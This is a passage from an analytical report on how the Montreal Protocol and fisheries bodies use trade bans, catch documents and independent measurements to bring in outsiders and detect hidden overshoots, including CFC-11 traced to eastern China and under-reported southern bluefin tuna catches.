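Money is a less likely explanation for South Korea's decision to join, because the country expected its costs to be far above what the Multilateral Fund would pay and later agreed not to draw on the Fund. It did have other reasons to join, including public concern about the ozone layer, the ten-year delay for developing countries and signs that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs. Joining also did not immediately reduce its consumption of CFCs and halons, which was 11,500 ODP-tonnes in 1986 and 13,100 in 1994.

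The trade bans were not enough to bring in India and China, which had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, large home markets and the ability to make the chemicals themselves. Both told the other governments that they would join only if they received enough financial help. Few developing countries apart from Mexico joined until 1990, when the parties agreed to create the Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China.

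Export markets still influenced China after it joined. Its refrigerator exports fell 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, but companies that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. This helped persuade the government to bring forward its deadline for CFCs and halons by five years. The product ban did not start until 1993, so it cannot have caused the fall directly. Foreign buyers may have been preparing for the ban or may simply have preferred CFC-free refrigerators.

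The OECD found it impossible to separate the effects of the bans from those of the Fund. It thought the Fund had brought in India and China, after which the bans made it costly for almost anyone else to stay out. This resembles the ten-state model, in which an outsider gains by joining only once the treaty has enough members. The few states still outside in 1997 were mostly newly formed or at war, so they may have had a reason to join but no government able to ratify.

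### Kigali, where the ban has not started

HFCs offer a rough test of whether a trade ban is needed to draw states into an agreement, because the ban on trading them with non-parties does not start until 2033. About 65 states had ratified the Kigali Amendment when it took effect in January 2019. By late 2026 about 176 had, or 89 percent of the Protocol's parties. Nearly all states can therefore join without a ban in force.

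Ratification times for earlier amendments suggest the same conclusion. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, calculated that developing countries took an average of 7.8 years to ratify the London Amendment and 7.9 to ratify the Copenhagen Amendment. Industrial countries took 4.4 and 5.4 years. The London ban covered two widely used solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, while the first ban under Copenhagen, in 1995, covered only chemicals that hardly anyone used. If the bans had been decisive, one would expect a larger difference in ratification times, although some governments may have ratified the two amendments together.

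Governments had other reasons to ratify Kigali. Developing countries generally had to ratify before the Fund would pay for their HFC projects, and chemical companies wanted to sell the substitutes. The future ban may also have had some effect. A government can wait until 2032 to ratify and still avoid the ban, but companies plan their factories further ahead. In 2022, American industry groups cited the coming loss of markets when they argued for ratification.

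The comparison is weaker evidence about 1987, when the negotiators had neither universal membership nor an existing fund. Kigali added one group of chemicals to a treaty that every state had already joined and whose fund had been working for 25 years.

### Putting ozone commitments into trade agreements

The Protocol's sanctions cover only the controlled chemicals and related goods. Since 1994, some governments have also written ozone commitments into regional trade agreements, in which a few countries lower their tariffs for one another. A country that breaks such a commitment could lose trade privileges for many kinds of goods. Lundberg and colleagues counted 44 agreements that require members to comply with the Protocol or control ozone-depleting chemicals. In 36 of them, a government can take a breach to the agreement's dispute procedure.

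They first examined whether these agreements speed up ratification. For each of the four amendments of the 1990s, they compared the rate at which countries ratified with the number of trade agreements and ozone clauses each country had accepted. Each additional ozone clause was associated with a ratification rate between 10 and 180 percent higher, depending on the amendment and the statistical model. In one of the two models, none of the estimates for the clauses was statistically distinguishable from zero. The clauses came too late to influence any country that had ratified before 1994.

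The study then compared consumption in the three years before and the three years after a country signed a trade agreement. It used 265 agreements and 874 seven-year records of individual countries. For each chemical, the outcome was the difference between a country's consumption and its limit under the Protocol.

CFC consumption rose by about 980 ODP-tonnes relative to the limit after an agreement without an ozone clause, though on average countries stayed below the limit. It fell relative to the limit after an agreement with a clause. For halons, the clause roughly cancelled the rise. The clauses had no detectable effect on HCFCs or methyl bromide.

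There are several reasons to doubt that the clauses caused the difference:

- The result depends on when the clock starts. An earlier version of the study, by Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022), in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, repeated the analysis from the date each agreement took effect instead of the date of signature. The estimated effect of the clauses on CFCs was then much smaller and not distinguishable from zero. The three economists preferred the signature date because a country knows from then on that it may face a dispute.
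- The outcome can rise when consumption falls. Suppose a country has a limit of 100 tonnes and uses 40, which puts it 60 below. If the limit and the use both drop to zero, the difference is zero, and the study records an increase of 60. Comparing agreements with and without clauses solves this only if countries signed both kinds at similar stages of the phase-out.
- Clauses that a government could enforce through a dispute worked no better than the others. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that enforcement made no difference because most countries were already within their limits. But only eight of the 44 agreements lacked a dispute procedure, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

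The clauses also did nothing to stop countries from replacing one harmful gas with another. When a country's HCFC limit fell by 1 percent, its HFC emissions rose by about 0.2 percent, whether or not its trade agreements had an ozone clause.

### The objection from world trade rules

Most of the Protocol's parties also belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules seem to forbid what Article 4 requires. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) obliges members to treat the same product alike whichever member it comes from and prohibits most import and export bans. A party that buys CFCs from another party but refuses them from a non-party appears to break both rules.

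Under the exceptions in GATT's Article XX, a member may restrict trade if this is necessary to protect health, or if the restriction relates to conserving an exhaustible natural resource and the member also restricts its own production or consumption. The member must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use the measure as disguised protection for its own industry.

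Article 4 of the Protocol fits these exceptions fairly well, since the parties restrict their own industries and leave complying non-parties alone. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a note for Pacific island governments, argues that trade rules do not prevent such bans as long as they mirror the restrictions that parties apply to one another. The Protocol's bans did not quite do so, because during the phase-out parties could still trade CFCs among themselves but not with non-parties. The exemption for complying non-parties is therefore a better defence, because it means the parties treat a country according to its conduct, whether or not it has joined.

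No WTO panel has ruled on the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. The OECD reported that no dispute over them had arisen by 1997, and no government has brought one to the WTO since. Almost every country has joined the Protocol, so few governments have had a reason to complain.

The shrimp–turtle dispute suggests how a case might go. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that this could count as conservation, but ruled against the ban because of how the United States had applied it, including by negotiating seriously with only some exporting countries. In 2001 they accepted a revised version. A measure that rests on a widely supported treaty should be easier to defend than one that a single government designs alone.

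### Smuggling

Another objection is that limits and bans create a black market. The OECD cited an estimate that illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals amounted to 20,000 tonnes a year. That is about half of the 39,700 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and halons that the EU consumed in 1994.

Industrial countries had stopped making CFCs for their own use by 1996, but people there still owned refrigerators and air conditioners that needed them. Substitutes cost more, and smugglers who brought CFCs into the United States also avoided its tax on them. Supplies came from old stocks, from factories in developing countries that could still produce legally, and from countries such as Russia that had missed their deadlines.

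Smugglers could disguise illegal CFCs as legal shipments. Recycled CFCs do not count towards a country's limit, so smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled. They could also declare that a cargo was in transit to a developing country, then sell it in the country it was passing through.

In 1997 the parties agreed that every government must license its imports and exports of the chemicals. This lets governments compare records. If one country licenses 500 tonnes of exports to another, but the other licenses only 300 tonnes of imports from it, 200 tonnes need explaining. The parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with any member that failed to set up a licensing system.

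The parties did adopt a trade measure against members that overshoot. A party that is still making a chemical after its deadline may not export used or recycled stocks of it, except for destruction. This stops the party from passing off new production as recycled and gives it a reason to use its recycled stock at home. Russia had already, in July 1996, limited its exports to developing-country parties and members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

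These measures are mild compared with suspending a member's trading rights, which the parties had never done by 2022, according to Lundberg and colleagues.

Smuggling is a weaker objection to Article 4 than to the phase-out schedule. Most of the smuggled supply came from treaty members, some of which could still legally make substances that others had banned. The OECD thought more money for developing countries would have let them stop production sooner, leaving smugglers less legal production to use as cover.

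### Import bans on bluefin tuna

Fisheries organisations have a problem with outsiders that the Protocol does not, because a fishing vessel can change its nationality. Some countries run open registers, which let foreign owners fly their flag for a fee. If such a country does not belong to the organisation that manages a stock, its vessels are not bound by that organisation's quotas.

In the mid-1990s, members of ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, identified Belize, Honduras and Panama as flags of this kind, partly by using import records. They had agreed in 1994 to warn such countries first and to ban their fish if nothing changed. In 1996 they decided to ban imports of Atlantic bluefin tuna from all three. The bans on Belize and Honduras began in 1997 and the one on Panama in January 1998.

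A ban like this cuts a country off from most of the market for high-value bluefin, because Japan, an ICCAT member, buys most of the world's supply. Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and the members lifted the ban on Panama the following year. Honduras joined in 2001 and Belize in 2005, and by then the members had lifted the bans on both.

The timing suggests that the bans worked, and the three governments had little to gain from joining other than an end to the bans. They also had little to lose, because a country with an open register earns some fees from a tuna vessel but the profit from the fish goes to an owner abroad. Giving up a few vessels is much easier than closing an industry that employs a country's own citizens.

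The bans did less to stop the vessels, whose owners could register them under another flag. In 2002 ICCAT's members therefore began listing the large vessels that had permission to fish, and agreed to refuse tuna from any large vessel not on the list, whatever flag it flew.

ICCAT has used trade measures against members too. In 1999 it agreed to ban bluefin imports from Equatorial Guinea, a member that was exporting bluefin without a quota. The ban lasted until 2004. Under a 1996 rule, a member that exceeds its bluefin quota in two management periods in a row has at least 125 percent of the excess deducted from a later quota and may face import restrictions. Without the extra 25 percent, a member would lose nothing overall by catching the fish early.

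### Catch documents

To enforce a ban on one country's fish, customs officers need to know which country caught them. In 1993, ICCAT's members began requiring a document with each shipment of frozen bluefin. It named the flag state and the area of the catch, and an official of that state had to confirm it. By adding up the tonnages on these documents, members could estimate how much an outsider was catching even if it reported nothing. If a country claims to catch 200 tonnes and importers hold documents for 700, it has under-reported by at least 500.

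The early documents covered only fish that crossed a border, so a country could still hide catch that was eaten at home. In 2008 ICCAT replaced them with a catch document that tracks the fish from capture, through any fish farm, to the final buyer. An electronic version followed in 2016. The organisation that manages Antarctic waters has used a similar system for toothfish since 2000.

Catch documents have a legal advantage over a ban on a named country, because importers ask everyone for the same paper. But they depend on the honesty of the official who signs them. They work best when most of a catch is sold in a few cooperating markets, as bluefin is. A cheap fish sold in dozens of countries would be much harder to control.

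### The EU and the Faroe Islands

In 2013 the EU used trade measures against the Faroe Islands, whose government had a real fishing industry to protect. The coastal states of the north-east Atlantic had divided Atlanto-Scandian herring by fixed percentages, and the Faroe Islands' share was 5.16 percent. The Faroese government thought this too low, left the arrangement and set itself a quota of 105,230 tonnes, 17 percent of the agreed total.

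From 28 August 2013, the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel caught from these stocks under Faroese control. It also closed its ports to vessels carrying such fish, except in emergencies. The EU was an important customer, but the Faroese could still sell elsewhere, including in Russia.

The Faroe Islands govern themselves within the Kingdom of Denmark but are outside the EU. Denmark, an EU member, therefore had to bring a WTO complaint against the EU on their behalf in November 2013. It argued that the ban broke the rules on equal treatment, import bans and the transit of goods. The WTO set up a panel in February 2014, but the two sides settled before the panel ruled, so it remains unclear whether trade rules permit such a measure.

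Under the settlement, the Faroe Islands limited their 2014 herring catch to 40,000 tonnes, and the EU lifted its measures that August. The limit was 62 percent below their 2013 quota, but the agreed total had also fallen by about a third, to 418,487 tonnes. Their share fell from the 17 percent they had claimed to 9.6 percent, which was still almost twice their original percentage.

It is hard to say how much the measures contributed, because the mackerel agreement of March 2014 had given the Faroese a share of that stock, which may have made it easier for them to give way on herring. The pressure seems to have reduced one year's catch, but it did not produce a lasting division of the herring. The coastal states still had no agreed shares in October 2026.

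### The 2026 measures against Russia

In June 2026 Russia's fellow members of NEAFC, the fisheries organisation for the north-east Atlantic, agreed to limit Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, about 2% of the 67,548 tonnes it had set itself.

Russia objected, so the limit does not bind it under NEAFC's rules. The measures bind the other members, which have promised not to help Russian vessels fish beyond the limit. Article 4 likewise restricts only the parties.

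Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports that once the Russian catch passes 1,495 tonnes, members' vessels may not take fish from Russian vessels at sea or refuel them. The EU, the UK and Iceland apply the same rules in their own waters and refuse Russian vessels entry to their ports. Norway, the Faroe Islands and Greenland had not agreed to these additional measures.

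The limit applies to the whole Russian fleet. According to Swissinfo's *Entran en vigor las medidas para sancionar a Rusia por la* (2026), the restrictions start as soon as the combined catch exceeds it. A vessel that has caught only 50 tonnes can therefore lose access to ports because of what others have caught. A fleet-wide limit is simpler to enforce than a limit for each vessel, but it gives an individual captain no reason to catch less.

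The measures took effect on 28 August 2026, but the EU had applied them since 3 July. The Brussels Times (2026) reported that the EU turned away vessels carrying Russian mackerel that summer. There is no sign yet that Russia has lowered its quota.

Despite the measures, Russian vessels can still refuel from Russian tankers, transfer fish to Russian cargo ships and land their catch at home. The European Commission said that Russian vessels make more than 100 transfers a year in the NEAFC area without proper monitoring. It called the measures important but "not sufficient", and asked the other members to apply them in their own waters and to ban all transfers at sea.

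The EU has also limited its imports of Russian fish as part of its sanctions over the war in Ukraine, which include a complete ban on cod. This makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the mackerel measures. It may also weaken them, because a penalty works best when the target can end it by changing its behaviour, and Russia may expect the EU to keep restricting its trade however little mackerel it catches.

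At NEAFC's session in November 2026, the head of the Russian delegation objected to turning the organisation's recommendations into a tool of political pressure. He blamed overfishing on the failure to agree on quota shares and on the fishing states' competing claims, Fishnews reported. The six coastal states' own quotas for 2026 support his argument, since they exceeded the total allowable catch even without Russia's. But Russia's quota was nearly five times its 2004 level.

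The other members attached penalties to Russia's limit for 2027 as well. No other member faces a penalty for exceeding its share, because they have not agreed on the shares.

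## What independent measurements revealed about hidden overshoot

Compliance checks under the Montreal Protocol rely on governments' own reports, so they can miss a hidden overshoot. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that wants stricter controls, says in its *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) that outside experts do not verify these reports, whereas they do verify reports under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

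Scientists can also measure the states' combined total. CFCs from every country mix in the same air, which researchers can sample without access to any factory. Suppose ten states each have a limit of 10 tonnes and each reports exactly 10, but air measurements show that they released 120 in total. At least one state exceeded its limit, but the measurements can't show whether one state released the extra 20 tonnes or all ten released 2 each. Attribution, which means assigning the excess to a particular state, takes different evidence from detection and usually more time.

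### Detecting new CFC-11

CFC-11 was the main gas in insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the limit reached zero everywhere in 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but each year there should be less left to leak.

The calculation starts from a simple balance:

emissions = natural destruction − fall in the amount in the air

In round numbers, suppose the air holds 5.75 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys one part in 57.5 each year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the amount in the air falls by 46,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 54,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 33,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 67,000 tonnes.

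Those are the emissions that Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated from air samples at remote sites. The concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. They estimated average emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for the first period and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014 to 2016. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or 25 ± 13 percent. (The ranges are one standard deviation, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside them.)

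A slower fall in CFC-11 concentrations could also mean that the atmosphere was destroying less of the gas, for example because winds were carrying less of it up to where sunlight breaks it down. But two other observations pointed to higher emissions. Most factories are in the Northern Hemisphere and air crosses the equator slowly, so new emissions raise northern concentrations first. The difference between the hemispheres grew by 50 percent after 2012. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia also became rich in CFC-11, which it had not been before 2013.

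Montzka and colleagues then ran detailed models of the atmosphere with the actual winds of those years. Changes in the winds explained part of the slowdown, so the estimated increase in emissions might be up to 50 percent too high. But when the models held emissions constant, the simulated concentration fell faster than the measured one, and the difference between the hemispheres did not grow.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that the extra gas probably came from new CFC-11 that somebody was making without reporting it. Old foam, perhaps from insulated houses being demolished, could explain the figures only if the share of gas escaping from old products each year had doubled in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

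Detection took about five years, from the start of the rise in emissions in 2013 to the paper's publication in May 2018. One reason is that an extra 13,000 tonnes changes the amount in the air by only about a quarter of one percent a year, which unusual winds can hide for a while. Scientists presented the uneven decline at conferences in 2016 but could not yet tell whether emissions or air movement explained it.

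### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country released the gas, let alone which province. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there record a steady background level, with peaks when polluted air arrives.

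A wind model shows where the air measured at a station has been. It releases thousands of simulated particles at the station, runs the weather backwards for up to 30 days, and tracks where the particles passed close to the ground. From this, it estimates how much each region's emissions would raise the station's reading on a given day.

With two regions, A and B, two days of readings are enough for a simplified calculation. Suppose that on Monday, every 1,000 tonnes of yearly emissions from A adds 0.4 units to the reading, and every 1,000 tonnes from B adds 0.1. On Tuesday the wind has changed and the effects are reversed. If the station reads 5 units above background on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, then:

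0.4A + 0.1B = 5
0.1A + 0.4B = 2

The only solution is A = 12 and B = 2, so region A emits 12,000 tonnes a year and region B emits 2,000. Real cases involve many more regions and thousands of readings, and both the readings and the wind data contain errors. Researchers therefore start from a prior estimate and look for the map of emissions that fits best overall. They repeat the work with several models to see how much the answers differ.

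Rigby and colleagues estimated that emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reported that the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, partly because the two stations receive little air from western China and many other parts of the world have no suitable station.

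This study appeared on 23 May 2019, a year after the first and about six years after emissions began to rise. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already visited Chinese foam companies and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The two kinds of evidence support each other, since the visits showed what companies were doing with the gas and the air measurements showed that the amounts were large.

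Emissions of other gases suggested that producers were making CFC-11 in the region as well as using it there. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process also yields CFC-12. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013.

### The fall in emissions

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017, which accounts for 60 ± 30 percent of the global decline over the same period. Both declines came before the pandemic slowed industry in 2020.

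China inspected its industry in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. The published measurements probably contributed to this, but some producers may have stopped before the first paper came out. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018. The inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production compared with what the measurements implied, so the official record does not show who made most of the gas or why they stopped.

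The measurements also do not show how much CFC-11 the producers made. The Protocol limits production, but stations detect emissions, and much of the gas in new foam stays there for decades. Extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes imply production of 26,000 tonnes if half of the gas escapes while a factory makes the foam, and 65,000 tonnes if only a fifth escapes. Estimates of unreported production from 2013 to 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

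*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) cites estimates that unexpected CFC-11 emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes from 2012 to 2019, and that the stock of CFC-11 in foam grew by 146,000 to 1.32 million tonnes. That foam will keep leaking even if no more CFC-11 is ever made. Still, scientists expect limited damage to the ozone layer, provided the decline in emissions lasts.

### HFC-23

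A similar discrepancy remains unresolved for HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn it, and since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required its parties to destroy it "to the extent practicable".

HFC-23 emissions reached 17,300 ± 800 tonnes in 2019 and fell to 14,000 ± 900 tonnes in 2023, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024). The 2023 figure, equivalent to about 206 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, was still five times what governments had reported for 2021.

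Unlike CFC-11, HFC-23 forms in factories that operate openly, so the main question is how much of it they destroy. If a factory produces 2,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and burns 99 percent, as it reports, it should emit 20 tonnes. If its incinerator is out of service for 36 days and the gas escapes, it emits about 200 tonnes more. An inspector at the factory could easily check whether the incinerator was running, but a station hundreds of kilometres away cannot separate one plant's emissions from those of its neighbours.

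The legal position is also less clear than for CFC-11. The Amendment sets no numerical limit on a party's HFC-23 emissions, so high emissions don't prove that anyone broke the rule. A government could say that it had destroyed as much as was practicable, although this wouldn't explain why its reported emissions were too low.

### Gaps between the stations

For some gases, scientists can detect a rise in emissions but have little idea where it occurred. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* put the global increase from 2017 to 2020 at 3,000 ± 1,200 tonnes a year. The best estimate for eastern China was an increase of 1,000 tonnes, but the range was from a fall of 2,900 to a rise of 3,800, so the region could have caused all of the global increase or none of it.

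A large share of carbon tetrachloride emissions may come from outside the monitored regions. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* added its estimate for eastern Asia to earlier ones for the United States, western Europe and Australia. The total was about 23,000 tonnes a year, compared with a global estimate of 38,000. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so there may be no missing source. If there is one, it could be in India, Russia, eastern Europe or South America, none of which had good monitoring coverage.

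More stations would help, but governments have to agree on where to put them and who pays. In 2023 the parties asked for a list of possible locations and ways to fund them, and in 2024 they began evaluating sites. That year they also encouraged "relevant" countries to investigate for themselves why their HFC-23 reports were too low, according to NRDC, an American environmental group, and changed the reporting forms to clarify how to count gas that a factory produces in one year and destroys in the next.

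Governments returned to the discrepancy at their annual meeting in November 2025, where it was among the more contentious subjects, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Better atmospheric monitoring was still on the agenda for the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, IISD reported, and the HFC-23 gap remained a concern as that meeting opened, according to KT Press. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reported that a group of civil society organisations issued a joint statement there asking for better monitoring and compliance, including on HFC-23 and the regions without stations.

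### Southern bluefin tuna in Japan's markets

Scientists can't sample the sea for missing tuna the way they sample air for CFC-11, but most southern bluefin tuna ends up in Japan, where wholesale markets record their sales. In 2006 a panel of experts gave the commission that manages the stock a review comparing Japanese market data with the official catch.

The method resembles the balance for CFC-11. If Japanese markets sell 20,000 tonnes in a year, of which 9,000 were imported and 6,000 were reported by Japan's fleet, 5,000 tonnes are unexplained. The review suggested that fleets had substantially under-reported their catches for the previous 10 to 20 years. The head of Australia's fisheries agency said publicly that Japan had caught 12,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year for two decades, when its quota was about 6,000.

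The result depends heavily on assumptions about sales that the panel could not observe. Auctions handle only some of the fish. If they sold 8,000 tonnes and that was 40 percent of the market, total sales were 20,000 tonnes. If it was 50 percent, total sales were 16,000 tonnes, and the unexplained amount in the example shrinks from 5,000 tonnes to 1,000. Dealers may also resell fish, so the same tuna is counted twice, and frozen tuna may reach the market long after the year it was caught. Some of the unexplained fish could have come from foreign vessels.

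Japan acknowledged that its fleet had exceeded its 2005 quota by about 1,800 tonnes, but disputed the much larger estimates. It also questioned Australia's figures. Australian fishers catch young tuna in nets and tow them to cages for fattening, and they estimated the weight of the catch from a small sample of the fish. If the sampled fish averaged 15 kilograms and the whole catch averaged 17, the true catch would be 13 percent larger than the official one. A second panel examined the farms but did not settle the dispute. The commission never published the full market review, so outsiders can't easily check the review's estimates. The commission's official catch tables still omit the suspected extra catch.

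In October 2006 the commission cut Japan's annual quota from 6,065 to 3,000 tonnes, starting in 2007. The total allowable catch fell from 14,925 to 11,810 tonnes, so Japan bore nearly all of the reduction. The commission decides by unanimity, so the cut needed Japan's consent. Japan presumably preferred a smaller quota to a long dispute with the other members, though it never accepted the full accusation.

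The cut was large for a fisheries organisation but small compared with the alleged excess. It lowered Japan's quotas by about 17,000 tonnes in total from 2007 to 2011. The lower end of the Australian claim implies an excess of 120,000 tonnes over 20 years. As the stock recovered, Japan's quota rose to about 6,100 tonnes in 2018. This was 35 percent of the total allowable catch, down from 41 percent before the review, while Australia's share had hardly changed.

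Japan also gave its vessels individual quotas and began inspecting their landings. Since 2010 the commission has required a tag on every southern bluefin tuna and documents that follow the fish to market. These controls make another hidden overshoot harder, but the old catch figures are still unreliable. Scientists need those figures to work out how fast the stock can grow, so they have had to run their models with several estimates of past catches.

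### Comparing the cases

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 | Southern bluefin tuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders measured | Gas in the air | Gas in the air | Fish sold in Japan |
| Time to detection | About 5 years | Gap already visible when the duty began in 2020 | 10 to 20 years |
| Assigned to a state | At least 40–60% of the rise, to eastern China | Partly | Mostly to Japan, which disputed the amount |
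| What followed | Inspections in China, and emissions fell | Requests to investigate and new reporting forms | Japan's quota halved, then tags and catch documents |

The tuna case took longest to detect even though the records were in ordinary markets, because nobody had been comparing them regularly with the catch. Atmospheric scientists had been measuring CFC-11 since the 1970s, for reasons that had little to do with catching cheats, and so had a long record in which a change would show. (AI training releases no gas that everyone can sample, so checks on computing have to rely on other evidence.)

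China began its inspections before Rigby and colleagues had published, when the evidence against it consisted of the Hawaiian samples and the visits to foam companies. A response therefore did not require attribution, although attribution made it harder to blame someone else. Better measurements of HFC-23 have so far produced less action, perhaps because cutting emissions would impose costs on a large legal industry, whereas the Chinese government could treat illegal CFC-11 producers as criminals.

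The measurements did not in themselves oblige any government to act in any of the three cases. The Protocol's Implementation Committee considers only production that a party has reported, so if a party reports zero, the committee has no overshoot to examine, whatever is measured in the air. The Environmental Investigation Agency's briefing lists this among the gaps that the Secretariat has identified. Even if the committee could take up such a case, it would have to rule out legal sources. In 2023 factories legally made 222,190 tonnes of CFCs, nearly all of it as an ingredient for other chemicals, and monitoring stations cannot distinguish between leaks from that production and illegal gas.

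Measurements also come too late to prevent the overshoot they reveal. By the time Montzka and colleagues published, the new CFC-11 was in the air or in the walls of buildings, and by 2006 buyers had long since eaten the tuna. A state that expects to be found out may stay within its limit, but only if it also expects other states to respond.

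## Whether the rules or the circumstances produced the results

Industrial countries had almost stopped using CFCs within ten years of signing the Montreal Protocol. Fisheries organisations have existed for longer, but many of the stocks they manage are still overfished. The Protocol's rules, such as its trade bans and its lack of an objection procedure, may have helped, but the two regimes also manage very different things. A small number of companies made CFCs and could soon sell substitutes, while thousands of vessels fish for tuna, which has no known substitute.

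What the rules achieved depends on what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe that, so researchers have inferred it from estimates of national interest, early cuts in emissions and computer models, and they have reached different conclusions.

### What the United States stood to gain

The United States had a strong reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduced EPA estimates from the time of the treaty, with monetary figures in billions of 1985 dollars.

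| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits came largely from preventing skin cancer. The agency expected ozone loss to cause more than five million American deaths from the disease by 2165 if there were no controls. Halving CFC use would reduce that to about 200,000.

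Most of these deaths lay far in the future, so the total depends on how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. A benefit of $1 billion in 2100 was worth about $107 million in 1987 if discounted at 2 percent a year, but only $1.4 million at 6 percent. The agency used a low rate, but it estimated the benefits of acting alone at 65 times the cost, which leaves a lot of room for error.

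The calculation seems to have influenced policy. The Reagan administration was divided over CFC controls until a similar estimate from its Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument in favour of strict limits.

Sunstein compared this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Prominent studies suggested that the United States would lose more than it gained from Kyoto, even if every party complied, and it refused to ratify. European governments moved in the opposite direction. Britain, home to the large CFC producer Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted early controls on CFCs but later pushed for controls on greenhouse gases. Sunstein attributed these reversals mainly to what each government expected to gain or lose. They are hard to explain by governments' general attitudes to environmental treaties.

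Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, disputed Sunstein's reliance on cost-benefit analysis and his account of what motivates governments. Kyoto also differed from Montreal in its rules as well as its costs, since it had no trade bans against outsiders and set no limits for developing countries. Comparing only these two treaties therefore can't show whether the rules or the costs explain their different results.

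### Producers with something else to sell

CFC production was concentrated in a few companies, most of them based in the United States, Western Europe and Japan. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the world market. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified HFC-134a as a substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

In 1986 DuPont and other American producers dropped their opposition to international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argued that DuPont acted in its own economic interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a treaty offered the company new markets for more profitable chemicals. DuPont also faced the threat of regulation at home, and an international limit would bind its foreign competitors too.

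This is strong evidence that the Protocol had an easier task than a treaty whose main industry has nothing else to sell. But the companies might not have switched without the Protocol, because HFC-134a cost more than the CFC it replaced and customers had little reason to pay extra while CFCs remained legal.

### Would countries have cut anyway?

Many countries went further than the treaty required. In 1989 and 1990 industrial countries only had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, but Austria cut its consumption by 76 percent, according to a data report by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. (Others did worse, and Spain's consumption rose by 19 percent in 1990.)

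In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested whether early cuts like these needed a treaty. They asked whether each country was doing what suited it best given what the others were doing, which economists call Nash behaviour.

The theory predicts that, among countries with the same tastes, contributions rise with income in a straight line. Because all countries share one ozone layer, those with the same tastes should settle on the same level of other spending and contribute the rest of their income. If that level is 90, a country with an income of 100 contributes 10, one with 150 contributes 60, and one with 200 contributes 110.

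After allowing for differences in tastes, measured partly by political and civil freedoms, Murdoch and Sandler found that the cuts of the late 1980s followed a nearly straight line. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

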